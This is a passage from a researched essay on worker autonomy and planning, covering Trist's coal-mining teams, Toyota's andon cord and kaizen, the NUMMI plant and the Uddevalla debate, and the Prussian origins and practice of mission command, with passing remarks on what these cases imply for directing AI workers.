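But much of the gap between the two faces probably came from motivation. Cuttermen earned by the yard and fillers by the ton, and the pit paid for the extra work that groups made for each other, so nobody lost money by causing it. A filler who set his roof supports badly for the next shift may have known it, but he had little reason to care. On the composite face, 42 per cent of a man's possible earnings depended on the whole team's output. The composite team had also selected its own members, which may explain some of the difference in absence.

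Trist and colleagues deliberately picked two extremes, and they expected the best conventional faces to outproduce the worst composite ones. They claimed to have shown the direction of the effect but not its size. Measuring the size would take a much larger sample, like those economists later used to study decentralized firms in recessions.

Their second comparison removed the difference in pay. It covered two adjacent composite faces with the same equipment, pay agreement and seam conditions. On one, the men mostly kept to a single task and workplace, while on the other they moved around freely. The flexible team consistently extracted 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal, or 20 to 30 tons a week. When conditions deteriorated, one-day absences doubled in the less flexible team and stayed about the same in the flexible one. Flexibility therefore seems to help even when the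 incentives are the same, but the gain in output was small next to the 17-point gap in the first comparison. Both teams went straight on to the next task when they finished one, so comparing them can't show how much that practice contributed.

The later history of the mines also fits both explanations. Allsop and Wray, in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, found that the miners kept their autonomy through new payment systems and new machinery, and lost it only when full automation let managers monitor the work. Managers could then make decisions that had previously required someone at the face, and they could also see who was working hard.

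### When local adjustment harms the whole

Workers who adjust on the spot can make things worse for everyone else if their tasks depend on each other. On the less flexible composite face, each shift tried to clear all the delay it had inherited, because the men would not pass it on to their workmates. They all shared the same pay, so nobody gained at the others' expense. But it was sometimes more economical to catch up over two or three shifts, as the flexible team did. Trist and colleagues blamed the extra strain of trying to catch up in one shift for the rise in absence. The less flexible team also kept the two halves of its face closely in step, although the layout worked better with one half slightly ahead.

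These men had plenty of goodwill and local knowledge but too narrow a view of the cycle. Members of the flexible team got a wider view by rotating through the shifts, which taught them what each shift could reasonably manage. Rotation is practical for 41 men on one face, but much less so for a works the size of Bethlehem. Even the flexible team needed some coordination from outside. It avoided getting too far ahead because that could have disrupted the rest of the seam, and the pit's timetable for winding coal up the shaft still determined which shift did which tasks.

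## How Toyota gave detection and improvement to line workers

The miners on the composite face could rearrange their work among themselves, but on a car assembly line a worker who improvises can disrupt everyone's work downstream. Toyota therefore gave its line workers very little freedom to vary a job as they did it, but they could stop the line when something went wrong, and they helped rewrite the job afterwards.

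The engineer Taiichi Ohno (1912–1990) developed this system after the Second World War, and Western researchers later generalized it as lean production. Ohno's main aim was to make many models cheaply in small numbers, as he explained in *Toyota Production System* (Ohno, 2019), first published in Japanese in 1978. American carmakers had cut costs by making a few models in huge numbers. A factory that keeps switching models has more unforeseen faults and less time to recover the cost of a bad plan.

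### Jidoka: the loom that stopped itself

Jidoka means designing a machine or production line so that work stops when something abnormal happens. Ohno called it "autonomation", or automation with a human touch. The idea came from Sakichi Toyoda, the founder of the Toyota group, who made looms. A power loom that keeps running after a thread breaks weaves faulty cloth. According to Toyota's *The Inventions and Ideas of Sakichi Toyoda*, the loom he completed in 1897 stopped by itself when the crosswise thread broke or ran out, and the model his firm released in 1905 also stopped when a lengthwise thread broke. Operators no longer had to watch a loom constantly, so one operator could run several.

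Ohno saw the same danger in car factories. If a piece of scrap fell into an automatic press and broke the die, the press could turn out dozens or hundreds of bad parts before anyone noticed. He had most of Toyota's machines fitted with devices that stopped them when something went wrong.

Ohno also thought operators could do harm by quietly fixing every fault, because the supervisor would never hear about the faults and their causes would remain. He compared this to covering up something that smells. He therefore required workers on manual lines to push a stop button themselves if they saw anything abnormal.

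A person can stop the line for a problem nobody anticipated, whereas a loom can detect only the faults its inventor planned for, such as a broken thread. In *The Birth of Lean* (Shimokawa and Fujimoto, 2009), a collection of talks by people who shaped Toyota's management, one speaker wanted workers to stop the line even for exhaustion, because stopping might lead to a better posture or job rotation.

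### Andon: fifty-five seconds at one station

An andon is a signboard with a numbered lamp for each station on the line. Toyota described how it works in a 1992 booklet, which Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes at length. The timings for one job come from Spear and Bowen (1999), in *Decoding the DNA of the Toyota Production System*. They spent four years studying more than 40 plants, only some of which followed Toyota's system. At Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, a worker installed the right front seat of a Camry in seven tasks, while the car moved through his zone at a fixed speed. With a rope overhead, a late job would go like this:

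- **0 seconds:** The car enters the zone.
- **31 seconds:** The worker should have finished the fourth task, which is installing the front seat bolts.
- **33 seconds:** The car passes the sixth of ten marks on the floor. He is still on the fourth task, so he and his team leader can both see that he is late. He pulls the rope, and the lamp for his station lights up.
- **33 to 55 seconds:** The line keeps moving while the team leader hurries over to help. If they solve the problem in time, the line never stops.
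- **55 seconds:** If they haven't solved it, the line stops at the "fixed position", which is the end of one complete job.

Waiting until the fixed position to stop the line gives the team leader time to help and keeps the stations in step, so a worker further down the line doesn't have to stop with a bolt half tightened.

Toyota expected workers to ask for help as soon as they had a problem. If workers decide for themselves when a problem is big enough to mention, others hear about it late, and by then the evidence of its cause may be gone. Spear and Bowen noted that this expectation surprises managers elsewhere, who usually encourage people to try to solve a problem first. Each worker had one particular person to call, who also had a designated helper. In some plants this chain had three to five links and ended with the plant manager.

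Toyota's team leaders can respond quickly only if they are usually free. Suppose that each worker needs help once in 40 cycles, and that each call takes the leader one cycle. By the formula from Garicano's model, she could just keep up with 40 workers, but she would never be free when somebody called. With 20 workers, she is busy half the time, so about half the calls have to wait. With five workers, only about one in eight calls has to wait. Toyota's quick response depends on paying for people who have time to spare, which a planner trying to supervise as many workers as possible would regard as waste.

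### One misfitting part

Suppose a batch of seats arrives with the bolt holes slightly out of line, so the front bolts go in crooked. A car leaves the seat station every 55 seconds, and 120 cars are between that station and final inspection. Repairing a seat with crooked bolts later takes ten minutes. All the figures except the 55 seconds are illustrative.

In a planner-only system, the worker puts in the bolts as instructed. *Jobs and People*, a National Academies Press chapter on the American car industry, described plants like this, where supervisors were under pressure to keep the line moving and workers had little incentive to take more than minimal care or to check what earlier stations had done. The first crooked seat reaches inspection after 110 minutes, when 120 more cars have already passed the seat station. If the planners need another half hour to trace the fault and send down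 an instruction, 33 more cars pass.

Now suppose the worker is conscientious and tells his supervisor immediately, but neither is allowed to stop the line. The planners still need half an hour, so 33 crooked seats get through. Everyone is willing, so this loss comes purely from the information problem.

Under andon, a worker who sees the first crooked seat pulls a rope, and the line stops at the end of his cycle, before that seat moves on. The team leader then takes four minutes to find good seats while 200 people on the line wait.

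| | Crooked seats passed on | Hours of work lost |
|---|---|---|
| Worker carries on until inspection finds the fault | 153 | 25.5 |
| Worker reports it, but the line keeps moving | 33 | 5.5 |
| Worker pulls the rope, and the line stops for four minutes | 0 | 13.3 |

Stopping the line is much better than letting the worker carry on in silence, but on these numbers it takes more than twice as many hours as a prompt report. Ohno argued that stopping forces everyone to notice the problem, so somebody removes the cause. If a report led only to repairs and the bad seats came back twice more, the repairs would take 16.5 hours in all, more than the stop. *The Toyota Way*, a management book, opens its chapter *Build a Culture of Stopping to Fix Problems* with Ohno's saying that no problem found by stopping the line should wait past the next morning, because a factory that makes a car every minute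 will have the same problem again the next day.

### Kaizen: changing the standard

Kaizen, the continual improvement of a job in small steps, starts from standardized work, an exact written method that everyone follows until someone formally changes it. Toyota specified its jobs more tightly than the typical American plant that Spear and Bowen used for comparison. At the American plant, a worker could put in a seat's front bolts before or after the rear ones, and tighten each bolt as he went or all of them at the end. This freedom made it hard to tell which way of working had caused a bad result.

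Spear and Bowen argued that Toyota treated each specified job as a pair of hypotheses, that the worker can do the job as written and that doing it that way produces a good result. The worker tests both every 55 seconds. If he falls behind, at least one hypothesis is wrong, so he needs more training or the job needs a new design, whereas Taylor's planners would have learned only that he was slow.

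Workers at Toyota also helped to write the next version of a standard. Ohno expected a production worker to be able to write a standard work sheet that others could understand, as quoted in *Standardized Tasks Are the Foundation for Continuous Improvement and Employee Empowerment*, another chapter of the same management book. Lean Blog's *#TBT* (2016) notes that Ohno also cited Henry Ford's view that standards should not come from above.

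To change a job, the workers first study how they do it now, then say what they will alter and what result they expect. They try the change under the guidance of a teacher, usually their supervisor, and compare the result with their prediction. If the change works, it becomes part of the standard that everyone who does the job has to follow.

Spear and Bowen watched one group present its work on shortening the time a machine took to switch between parts. The group had cut it from 15 minutes to seven and a half, but had hoped for five. Hajime Ohba, who ran Toyota's support centre for suppliers, asked why they hadn't reached five, and whether the machine needed four bolts or could use two. He also wanted them to see that five minutes had been a wish, because they had never predicted how much time each change would save. Without those predictions, they couldn't learn which of their assumptions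 was wrong.

The most impressive results came from a mattress factory owned by Aisin Seiki, a Toyota group company. At first, its workers only did standardized work. After a leader taught them to frame problems and test solutions, one team redesigned how it attached edging tape and cut defects by 90 per cent. Between 1986 and 1997 the factory went from making 200 styles of mattress to 850 and doubled its productivity. There was no comparison factory, and the improvements included thousands of changes to jobs, supply links and production lines, so nobody can say how much came from the workers' own ideas. One of the two researchers who reported these results had also spent five months on a Toyota team promoting the system at a supplier's plant.

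Even in a plant that uses none of Toyota's methods, workers can have useful ideas that planners missed. At General Motors' plant in Tarrytown, engineers had planned every detail of moving the trim departments without asking the workers, until two supervisors suggested doing so. According to *Jobs and People*, the workers made hundreds of suggestions, and the supervisors adopted many of them.

### Reporting, stopping, proposing and deciding

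A planner can grant the rights to report, stop, propose and decide separately, to a machinist or to an AI worker, so describing all this as giving planning back to the workers is too simple. Taylor granted some of those rights too.

| Right | Taylor's machinist | Toyota's line worker |
|---|---|---|
| Report a problem | Yes, to a boss on the floor or on the planners' forms | Yes, to a particular person who must come at once |
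| Stop the work | At most his own lathe, at the risk of his bonus | Yes, the whole line if help fails |
| Propose a change | Yes, and managers tested it | Yes, and he helped to test it |
| Decide on the method | No | Only with his team and supervisor, and only for later cycles |

The clearest difference from Taylorism is that Toyota's line workers had the right to stop the line. A stopped line is much harder to ignore than a machinist's proposal, which planners could set aside.

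Toyota's managers and engineers kept the larger decisions, including the car's design and the production rate. A worker who found a bracket awkward to fit could say so but couldn't redesign it. MacDuffie and Krafcik (1992), in *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High Performance Manufacturing*, found the same division in lean car plants generally. Engineering requirements determined the output and the basic framework of production, while teams of workers wrote and revised the detailed job specifications. Workers had to follow a specification until they had revised it. Sugimori, Kusunoki and Cho, Toyota managers who described the system in 1977, said that workers took an active part in "running and improving their own workshops", which is accurate if "workshops" excludes the car's design and the production rate.

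Ohno reduced how much the centre had to schedule. Planners sent the list of cars only to the final assembly line. Each station then drew the parts it needed from the one before, using cards called kanban, and the earlier station made only enough to replace them. The cards worked partly like prices in Hayek's account, because a worker who received one knew what the next station needed without having to know why.

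Senior managers could also insist firmly on targets. In 1973 Toyota asked its affiliate Daihatsu to build a cheap new model, and Daihatsu's production engineers said they needed a new 10,000-square-foot building. Ohno refused, because the car could never pay for the building, and left Daihatsu to find another way. Michikazu Tanaka, the Daihatsu manager who told the story in *The Birth of Lean*, agreed to try, although he wasn't especially confident.

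In Toyota's account, machines may stop work but not propose improvements. Toyota's *Production System* still maintains that machines, robots and IT cannot evolve any further on their own and that only humans can carry out kaizen. This is plausible for looms and presses, but it doesn't follow for AI systems that can write a revised procedure and test it.

### Evidence from 62 assembly plants

The best statistical evidence that such practices work comes from the International Assembly Plant Study, which began in 1986. By May 1990 its researchers had visited 90 car plants, and 70 plants had answered their survey. MacDuffie and Krafcik used the 62 that made ordinary cars in volume. They measured quality as defects per car, and productivity as the hours of work needed for a standard set of activities, adjusted for differences such as car size and options.

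In *Human Resource Bundles and Manufacturing Performance*, MacDuffie (1995) analysed a 1989–90 survey of 62 plants from this study to find out whether the practices worked separately or only together. He combined them into three indices: work organization, especially the use of teams; personnel policies, such as extensive training and performance-based pay; and buffers, the stocks of parts and the repair space that keep a line running when something goes wrong. Plants with teams, these personnel policies and small buffers consistently outperformed traditional mass production plants. Combinations of the indices predicted performance even better than the indices did separately, which suggests that each set of practices is worth more when a plant also has the others.

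MacDuffie and Krafcik's explanation for this is that small buffers expose faults, because there are few spare parts to hide them, and workers then need the training to find the cause and a reason to look for it. Under mass production, a worker gains if he fools the engineer into allowing too much time for a job, much as Taylor's men did. A worker who expects to stay employed has less to fear from showing how to do the work faster.

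So the study supports the whole package, but it can't show how much the cord contributed, or whether the gains came from better information or better motivation. Training improves information and performance pay improves motivation, but MacDuffie put both in the same index. Well-run companies may also have been more likely to adopt all the practices at once. Among the other factors MacDuffie and Krafcik allowed for, the age of the car's design, which line workers didn't control, mattered most, probably because newer designs were easier to build.

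### When the cord doesn't help

*The Birth of Lean* says that some work, such as painting, can't stop halfway and needs other ways of exposing problems. A line with small buffers is also fragile, since one late delivery can shut the whole plant. MacDuffie and Krafcik thought that such a line would soon revert to mass production if managers let skills or trust decline. Toyota kept extra stock where machines broke down unpredictably or demand swung too widely. Critics of lean production called running with so little slack "management by stress".

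Fear is harder to deal with, because workers may be afraid to pull the rope even after a plant installs it and the lamps. Mark Graban, the consultant who writes Lean Blog, says that when a worker pulls the rope, a lamp shows his station number, a supervisor walks over, and he may have held up the line for nothing. If he doesn't pull it, he goes home at the same time and somebody else finds the defect later. Graban therefore thinks most workers outside Toyota will usually leave the rope alone. He blames this for many failed attempts to copy Toyota, though he gives no figures.

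As with soldiering, the information is missing because workers aren't motivated to share it. Graban judges a company by whether anyone has pulled the cord in the past month and what happened to them. He gives the most weight to how the supervisor responds to a worker who has pulled it for two false alarms in a row.

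## NUMMI and the dispute over lean as reformed Taylorism

When Toyota was preparing to build cars in California in the early 1980s, its managers argued about whether to install the cord. *Stability and Change at NUMMI* (Adler, Goldoftas and Levine, 1997) reports one manager's recollection that some of them wondered whether American workers would pull it just to get a rest. The plant, New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI), was a joint venture with General Motors. GM contributed a closed factory in Fremont and marketed the main models, while Toyota designed the cars and ran the plant. Toyota brought its production system, including the cord, to Fremont almost unchanged, but adapted its employment practices to American conditions.

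GM had run the NUMMI factory from 1963 to 1982 with the same union, the United Auto Workers (UAW), and many of the same workers. NUMMI is therefore about as close as the car industry has come to an experiment on Toyota's system. It also became the main case in a dispute about whether lean production had replaced Taylorism or perfected it. A manager there described standardized work as "the intelligent interpretation and application of Taylor's time and motion studies."

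### One factory under two managements

The fullest account comes from Adler (1992), in *The ‘Learning Bureaucracy’*, who began visiting the plant in 1987.

| | GM-Fremont | NUMMI |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial engineers setting work methods | 82 | None |
| Job classifications for production workers | Over 80 | 1 |
| Absenteeism | About 25% | 2.5% |
| Grievances | Over 700 open at closure | About 30 filed in four years |
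| Hours of work per car (1978 and 1986) | 43.1 | 20.8 |
| Hours per car, adjusted for differences in the cars, welding automation and breaks | 29.1 | 19.6 |
| *Consumer Reports* reliability score | 2.6–3.0 | 3.6–3.8 |

Adler took the hours from John Krafcik, who had been a quality engineer at NUMMI. Adler's paper lists the adjusted total for GM-Fremont as 48.5, but the two parts of that total add up to 29.1.

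Over 70 per cent of NUMMI's workers made suggestions each year, about six per employee, although one manager put participation closer to half. By 1991 participation had passed 85 per cent.

### What else changed in 1984

NUMMI's workforce was less similar to GM-Fremont's than it first appears. About 85 per cent of the people NUMMI hired had worked at GM-Fremont, but they were fewer than 1,900 of the 5,700 workers GM had laid off. The three days of tests and interviews for applicants probably explain little of the difference, because the union had a say in hiring and NUMMI took back almost every former employee who applied, including well-known militants. The difference came mostly from who chose to apply. Many former workers had already moved to GM plants in other states, and Adler thought those who didn't apply had probably found better alternatives.

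Those who did return had good reason to fear losing their jobs again. At the end of 1983, 40 per cent of the displaced workers were still unemployed, and those who had found work in other industries had taken pay cuts of around 40 per cent. Carlos Romero, an assembly-line worker, told Adler that the plant was still run on "fear tactics". George Nano, chair of the union's bargaining committee, replied that plenty of other plants had closed and laid people off without any such improvement, because their managers had gone on as before. That is a good argument that fear was not the whole explanation, though it may still have been necessary.

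NUMMI also offered more job security than GM had, so workers had less reason to hide faster methods. In its contract, NUMMI promised to cut managers' salaries and bring subcontracted work back into the plant before laying anyone off. When sales fell in 1987, it had 264 more workers than it needed. It assigned 100 of them to improvement projects and preparations for a new model, and absorbed the other 164 by rotating everyone through 128 hours of training.

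The car was different too. Krafcik's adjustments remove more than half of the raw gap in hours, and they don't account for how easily the parts went together. Toyota's designers were the best in the industry at making cars easy to assemble. Adler pointed out that NUMMI came close to the 18 hours per car at its sister plant in Takaoka, Japan, which shows that Toyota's methods could work about as well with an American workforce that was ten years older on average. He also took this as a sign that the car's design wasn't the only cause of the gap, but the comparison can't show that because Takaoka was building much the same car.

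Workers at NUMMI also worked harder. GM-Fremont's engineers had set jobs to occupy an experienced worker for about 45 seconds of every minute, whereas NUMMI aimed for 57. That change alone would have cut GM-Fremont's adjusted 24.2 hours of production workers' time per car to about 19.1, compared with 16.3 at NUMMI. It could therefore account for roughly two-thirds of the gap, leaving a third for better methods, lower absence and everything else. This estimate is rough because GM's 45 seconds was a target and nobody measured what workers did with the rest of the minute.

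Some of those idle seconds existed because GM's planners didn't know how long jobs took. Workers slowed down when an engineer was watching, as Taylor's machinists had done. Bill Borton, who ran NUMMI's stamping department, said one of his press lines went from 240 pieces an hour to nearly 400 in two years. He credited over 90 per cent of the increase to training and workers' suggestions.

### Democratic Taylorism

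In the GM system, engineers planned the jobs, but their plans had little effect on the work. Joel Smith, the UAW's West Coast representative, described the routine to Adler. An industrial engineer designed a job in his office, using a manual of standard times for each movement. The foreman nodded, redesigned the job to his own liking and told the worker to do it that way or leave. The worker nodded, then did it however he could. The engineer never found out, so he couldn't improve the plan.

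At NUMMI, a team of about six workers began by learning how to analyse a job. They timed each other with stopwatches, divided the best performance into small parts and looked for a better way to do each part. Running between stations was forbidden, because the aim was a pace that people could keep up. The team leader then compared the result with the other shift's version, and the better one became the standard for both shifts. The team also had to reach agreement with the teams before and after it on the line. Everyone then had to follow the standard to the second until the teams changed it.

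The work was therefore much more standardized than it had been under GM, although planning was less separate from execution. Adler called this "democratic Taylorism", as opposed to a despotic kind in which managers impose the standards. He argued that researchers had failed to distinguish the technical side of Taylorism (the division of labour, standard methods and formal rules) from its social side (who has authority over them). Taylor had insisted on the technical side and on management's authority over it, and wrote that the duty of enforcing standards "rests with the management alone."

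NUMMI is good evidence that work can be strictly standardized without separating planning from execution. A standard can specify exactly how to fit a seat and still include what the people fitting seats have learned. So a planner who wants predictable work from people or AI workers doesn't have to write the method himself.

"Democratic" overstates the workers' control, though. Toyota still designed the car, and a team had authority only over its own jobs, subject to agreement with neighbouring teams. Borton said that in Japan the team leader usually did the analysis alone. NUMMI involved the workers because they had such a bad history with supervisors and engineers, so the practice was at least partly a way to win their trust.

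Workers complained about how the system operated. Bob Silva, a team leader in the union's opposition caucus, described a group leader who simply announced that the night shift had done the analysis and that this was now the method. He added that the night shift had many younger workers, who set a pace that older ones couldn't match. Lamar Huntzinger, who worked in assembly, said that the standards, even though workers wrote them, often left out tasks such as fetching parts from a storage bin or replacing a broken tool.

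Romero refused to cooperate at all. He was supposed to tell management when he had a few seconds to spare, but he asked why he would, when they would only fill them with more work. This is soldiering again, in a plant with no piece rates, because the no-layoff pledge that protected his job didn't protect his rest.

Adler called his conclusions provisional. He listed only 16 interviewees, four of them ordinary team members. Managers reviewed the first interviews before publication, though they asked for no changes. He did seek out critics, and none of them wanted to go back to the GM days. In NUMMI's own surveys, the share of people satisfied with their work rose from about 80 per cent to over 90 per cent by 1991.

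### Enabling and coercive rules

Adler extended the argument from car plants to bureaucracy in general. Written rules can serve to force compliance from workers whom managers expect to shirk, or to record and pass on the best known way of doing something. In *Two Types of Bureaucracy* (1996), he and Bryan Borys called the first kind coercive and the second enabling, and proposed four features that distinguish them:

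- **Repair:** people who use the procedure can fix it when it fails.
- **Internal transparency:** they can see how it works and the reasons behind it.
- **Global transparency:** they can see how their own task fits into the whole process.
- **Flexibility:** they may depart from the procedure when the circumstances call for it.

Taylor's instruction card did badly on all four, since the machinist could neither change it nor see the reasons behind it. NUMMI's standards did well on repair and internal transparency because the workers who followed them also wrote them. Negotiating with neighbouring teams gave workers some view of the wider process. But NUMMI, like Toyota's other plants, allowed very little flexibility within a cycle. Its standards were strict but still mostly enabling, so the distinction is more useful than a simple contrast between strict and loose rules.

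### Management by stress

The labour writers Mike Parker and Jane Slaughter rejected the idea that any of this was democratic. Their 1988 book on unions and the team concept called the system "management by stress". Adler quotes their example of absence. GM kept spare workers to cover absences, but at NUMMI the team leader usually filled in and so couldn't help anyone else. One person's absence made the whole team's day harder, so the team put pressure on its members to turn up. Parker and Slaughter argued that managers had arranged things this way. On their reading, much of the fall in absenteeism is evidence of pressure and little evidence of good morale.

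Rick Madrid, a team leader who liked NUMMI, described the same mechanism as loyalty. If he woke up ill or hung over, he knew nobody was there to replace him. The absence figures can't show which description is right, and each is probably true of some people.

Adler answered that the plant's internal survey hadn't found stress to be a widespread concern. But he admitted that low sales had made conditions easier at NUMMI. During 1987 it slowed the line from a car every 54 seconds to one every 78, and in 1988 it ran at under 60 per cent of capacity. By contrast, Mazda's plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, had to increase production steeply, and the promised trust and respect gave way to a great deal of stress. Its workers replaced their local union leaders in 1990.

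Pressure can also stop workers from contributing what they know. Silva said that overloaded teams had no time to analyse a bad standard, and workers exhausted by eight hours on the line wouldn't stay late to write suggestions. For a while, group leaders restarted the line without asking why somebody had pulled the cord. Teams in that position still have the right to rewrite their jobs but can't use it, so they follow somebody else's plan.

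### Volvo's alternative at Uddevalla

*The Machine That Changed the World* (1990), by James Womack, Daniel Jones and Daniel Roos, was the best-known defence of lean production at the time. They saw Toyota's system as a break with Henry Ford's, in which each assembler had one simple task and industrial engineers did the thinking. A lean plant, they argued, gave as many tasks and responsibilities as possible to the people on the line. Adler agreed about the responsibilities but thought the work itself still followed Taylor's principles.

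Volvo had tried to do without the assembly line at its plant in Uddevalla, Sweden, where about forty small teams worked in parallel, each building complete cars from kits of parts that a largely automated system prepared. A worker's cycle lasted 1.5 to 3.5 hours, compared with about a minute at NUMMI. Womack and his co-authors thought that bolting on more parts over a longer cycle did little to enrich the job.

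Adler and Cole (1993), in *Designed for Learning*, compared NUMMI with Uddevalla and favoured NUMMI. Uddevalla took about 40 hours to build a car and NUMMI about 21. They also argued that NUMMI was better at learning, because faults are harder to trace and improvements harder to pass on when every team builds a whole car in its own way.

Berggren (1994), in *Point/Counterpoint*, objected that they were presenting "revamped and intensified Taylorism" as the only effective way to learn. They had also miscounted the plant's assembly teams, reporting eight when it had eight in each of six assembly shops. With only eight teams, it could have built no more than 5,000 or 6,000 cars a year. He added that short cycles waste time because a car can't be divided into perfectly equal one-minute jobs. Everyone except the busiest worker has some unused seconds in each cycle, and the loss grows when the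 cars vary more. This loss seems to have been small at NUMMI, where jobs filled 57 seconds out of 60, but at GM-Fremont it could have been part of the 15 seconds that jobs left unused.

Berggren's strongest evidence was that two other Japanese ventures in North America, the Mazda plant in Flat Rock and a GM-Suzuki plant in Ontario, had the same kind of work design as NUMMI but were much less successful. A human resources manager at Flat Rock told him in 1993 that the workforce was very unhappy. If plants with the same standardized jobs had such different results, the jobs themselves can't explain NUMMI's success.

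The gap between Uddevalla's 40 hours per car and NUMMI's 21 doesn't settle much either. Adler and Cole conceded that a car's design strongly affects how long it takes to build, and that the industry ranked Toyota's designs first for ease of assembly and Volvo's fifteenth. They also reported that Uddevalla had already matched the productivity of Torslanda, Volvo's main plant. That comparison is fairer because the same company designed the cars. It suggests that giving workers a much larger share of the job didn't lower Volvo's productivity, and that NUMMI's lead had little to do with cycle length. Volvo announced Uddevalla's closure in November 1992 to save overheads when it had far too much capacity, and Adler and Cole agreed that poor performance wasn't the reason.

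### Changing to a new model

Japanese plants specified every movement but recovered from model changes faster than American plants, according to industry research that Adler cites. Burns and Stalker's mechanistic firms, by contrast, coped badly with new technology. After introducing a new model, Japanese plants took four months to return to normal productivity and American plants took five. Returning to normal quality took Japanese plants 1.4 months and American plants 11. Borton said that NUMMI could convert to a new line speed in four to six weeks, while a traditional plant might need six months to a year because its engineers had to recalculate every job from data that had little to do with how people really worked.

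NUMMI's own quality record was less steady. In 1989, owners reported 117 problems per 100 cars in the first 90 days. In 1990, when the Prizm replaced the Nova, the figure rose to 145, slightly worse than the industry average. Several new suppliers had started at the same time, and some of their parts needed more work. The figure returned to 117 the next year.

Adler, Goldoftas and Levine studied two later changeovers in *Flexibility Versus Efficiency?* (1999) and concluded that NUMMI was unusually good at both. They identified four reasons:

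1. The plant had routines for changing its routines, so people knew how to go about altering a job.
2. Workers and suppliers contributed to unusual tasks while carrying on with normal production.
3. Workers switched between periods of routine work and periods spent on improvement or preparation.
4. Separate groups prepared the new model while everyone else kept building the old one.

All four depended on training, trust and leadership. Standardization can therefore help a team adapt, since a team that knows exactly how it does a job now can see what the new model will change. But Toyota planned model changes years ahead and gave people time to prepare, so these changeovers are much weaker evidence about adapting to surprises. Adler also limited his claims for democratic Taylorism to stable work with little automation, such as car assembly.

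*Ergonomics, Employee Involvement, and the Toyota Production System* (1997), by the same three authors, examines NUMMI's changeover to its 1993 model, which went badly for the workers. Safety regulators afterward cited the plant for paying too little attention to ergonomics. Adler had already seen workers reaching directly overhead to fit parts to the underside of a car, which the plant could have avoided by tilting the car. Silva had complained that managers rotated people through exhausting jobs so that nobody would insist on changing them. Standardization makes such a job worse, because everyone has to repeat the same bad posture hundreds of times a shift. The changeover to the next model, two years later, went better.

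These injuries cast doubt on the claim that NUMMI put workers' knowledge into its plans. Workers with sore shoulders knew which jobs caused the pain. They could adjust the order of their movements, but an overhead job might need new equipment or a different part, which only managers and engineers could provide.

### What GM learned, and how NUMMI ended

GM had joined the venture partly to learn Toyota's methods, but it was slow to adopt them in its other plants. Few of its people learned the system well. The Federal Trade Commission had limited how many GM staff could work at NUMMI, and the company sent 16 managers for three years. Most other visitors came on short tours. Smith thought these visitors tended to focus on one practice and believe it was the key, when the practices only worked together.

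Managers also had to give up some of their power, and Adler doubted that many American managers would. His interviewees broadly agreed that NUMMI would have failed if the workers had changed their attitudes but the managers had not. He thought the system might spread mainly through new companies replacing failing ones. Toyota, meanwhile, moved some of its trainers from Fremont to its new plants in Kentucky and Ontario.

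GM pulled out of NUMMI in 2009 during its bankruptcy, and Toyota ended production there in April 2010. The closure is poor evidence against how the plant organized work, because it resulted from GM's collapse and Toyota's decision about where to build cars.

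## Mission command: stating the purpose and leaving the method

Toyota's line workers helped write the method for a job between cycles, but during a cycle they had to follow it to the second. Under mission command, the commander decides the purpose, the resources and the limits, while the subordinate decides how to achieve the purpose and changes that plan as events require. A lieutenant who finds a better route to a bridge can take it without first getting a standard changed.

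The US Army's *Mission Command* (2019) defines the doctrine as an approach to command that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation." The British Army's Centre for Army Leadership, citing doctrine from 2022, describes leaders who grant "freedom of action, with a reason why and within a clear intent." The British wording is more helpful because it includes the reason, without which a mission would be little more than a target.

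### Older than Taylor

Business writers often recommend mission command as a cure for Taylorism, but the Prussian army developed it before Taylor developed his system. The US Army traces the idea to the reforms that followed Napoleon's victory over Prussia at Jena in 1806, although its manual dates the battle to 1809. Drawing on German research, David Stahel (2025) says in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)* that these reforms encouraged later thinking, but he dates the real beginning to December 1858. That month Prince William, the new regent, ordered his generals to stop intervening too early in their subordinates' work. The main reasons given in the order were that interference took the joy out of military service and kept officers from learning to act independently.

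Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, made a different argument, based on information. He thought no plan could extend with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the main enemy force, because each battle created a new situation. But he didn't think subordinates' initiative was enough. *Strategy as Intent* (Bungay, 2011) describes the report Moltke wrote for the king about the 1866 war against Austria. Prussia had won, yet Moltke criticized both the lack of direction from above and the independent actions of the lower levels, which had often got units into difficulties and cost lives unnecessarily. His remedy, in guidance he issued in 1869, was to make sure subordinates understood the purpose of their orders. An order should contain everything they couldn't work out for themselves and nothing more, so orders from higher levels should be shorter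 and more general.

Some conservative officers, the "normal-tacticians", wanted binding rules and uniform formations. They doubted that anyone could coordinate a modern infantry attack if junior officers improvised. The army decided against them in its 1888 manual, 15 years before Taylor presented *Shop Management*. The German name *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics", came into use in the 1890s, and officers kept arguing about the approach into the next century.

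The US Army adopted mission command in the early 1980s, according to An Cosantóir, the magazine of the Irish Defence Forces. It entered business at about the same time, when Jack Welch quoted Moltke in a speech in December 1981, shortly after taking over General Electric. Bungay later contrasted Moltke's ideas with three premises he found in Taylor: that planners can know everything they need to, that planners and doers should be different people, and that there is only one right way to do a job. These premises describe Taylor's books more accurately than they describe the factories Nelson studied.

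### An order to take a bridge

A US Army order has five paragraphs: situation, mission, execution, sustainment (mostly supplies), and command and signal (who is in charge and how to reach them). Suppose a battalion commander wants one of her companies to take a bridge. With invented details, the important parts of the order might be:

- **Situation:** About 60 enemy soldiers hold the bridge. Their reserves are north of the river and could reach it by 8 a.m.
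- **Intent two levels up:** The brigade wants to capture a road junction south of the river before those reserves can interfere.
- **Intent one level up:** The battalion will keep the reserves north of the river until noon.
- **Task and reason:** The company will take the bridge by 6 a.m., in order to stop the reserves from crossing the river.
- **Resources and limits:** The company has a platoon of engineers, and artillery support until 9 a.m. It must not go east of the railway, where a neighbouring battalion is firing its own artillery.

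The company commander makes a plan and explains it to the battalion commander in what soldiers call a brief-back or backbrief. Suppose he says that once he has the bridge, he will chase the defenders north. She can now see that he thinks his job is to destroy the enemy, when it is to block a river crossing. If he had only repeated the order word for word, neither of them would have noticed the misunderstanding.

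At 5 a.m. his scouts report that the enemy has blown up the bridge and that the reserves are half an hour from a ford to the west. A detailed order would have given him routes, start times and a position for each platoon at the bridge. If he followed it, his company would be guarding a destroyed bridge while the reserves crossed at the ford. If he asked for new instructions and the answer took 40 minutes, the reserves would reach the ford before he heard back. Under the mission order he can send two platoons to the ford and report what he has done, because he knows why she wanted the bridge. If the ford were east of the railway, he would have to ask first, since the neighbouring battalion's shells might hit his men.

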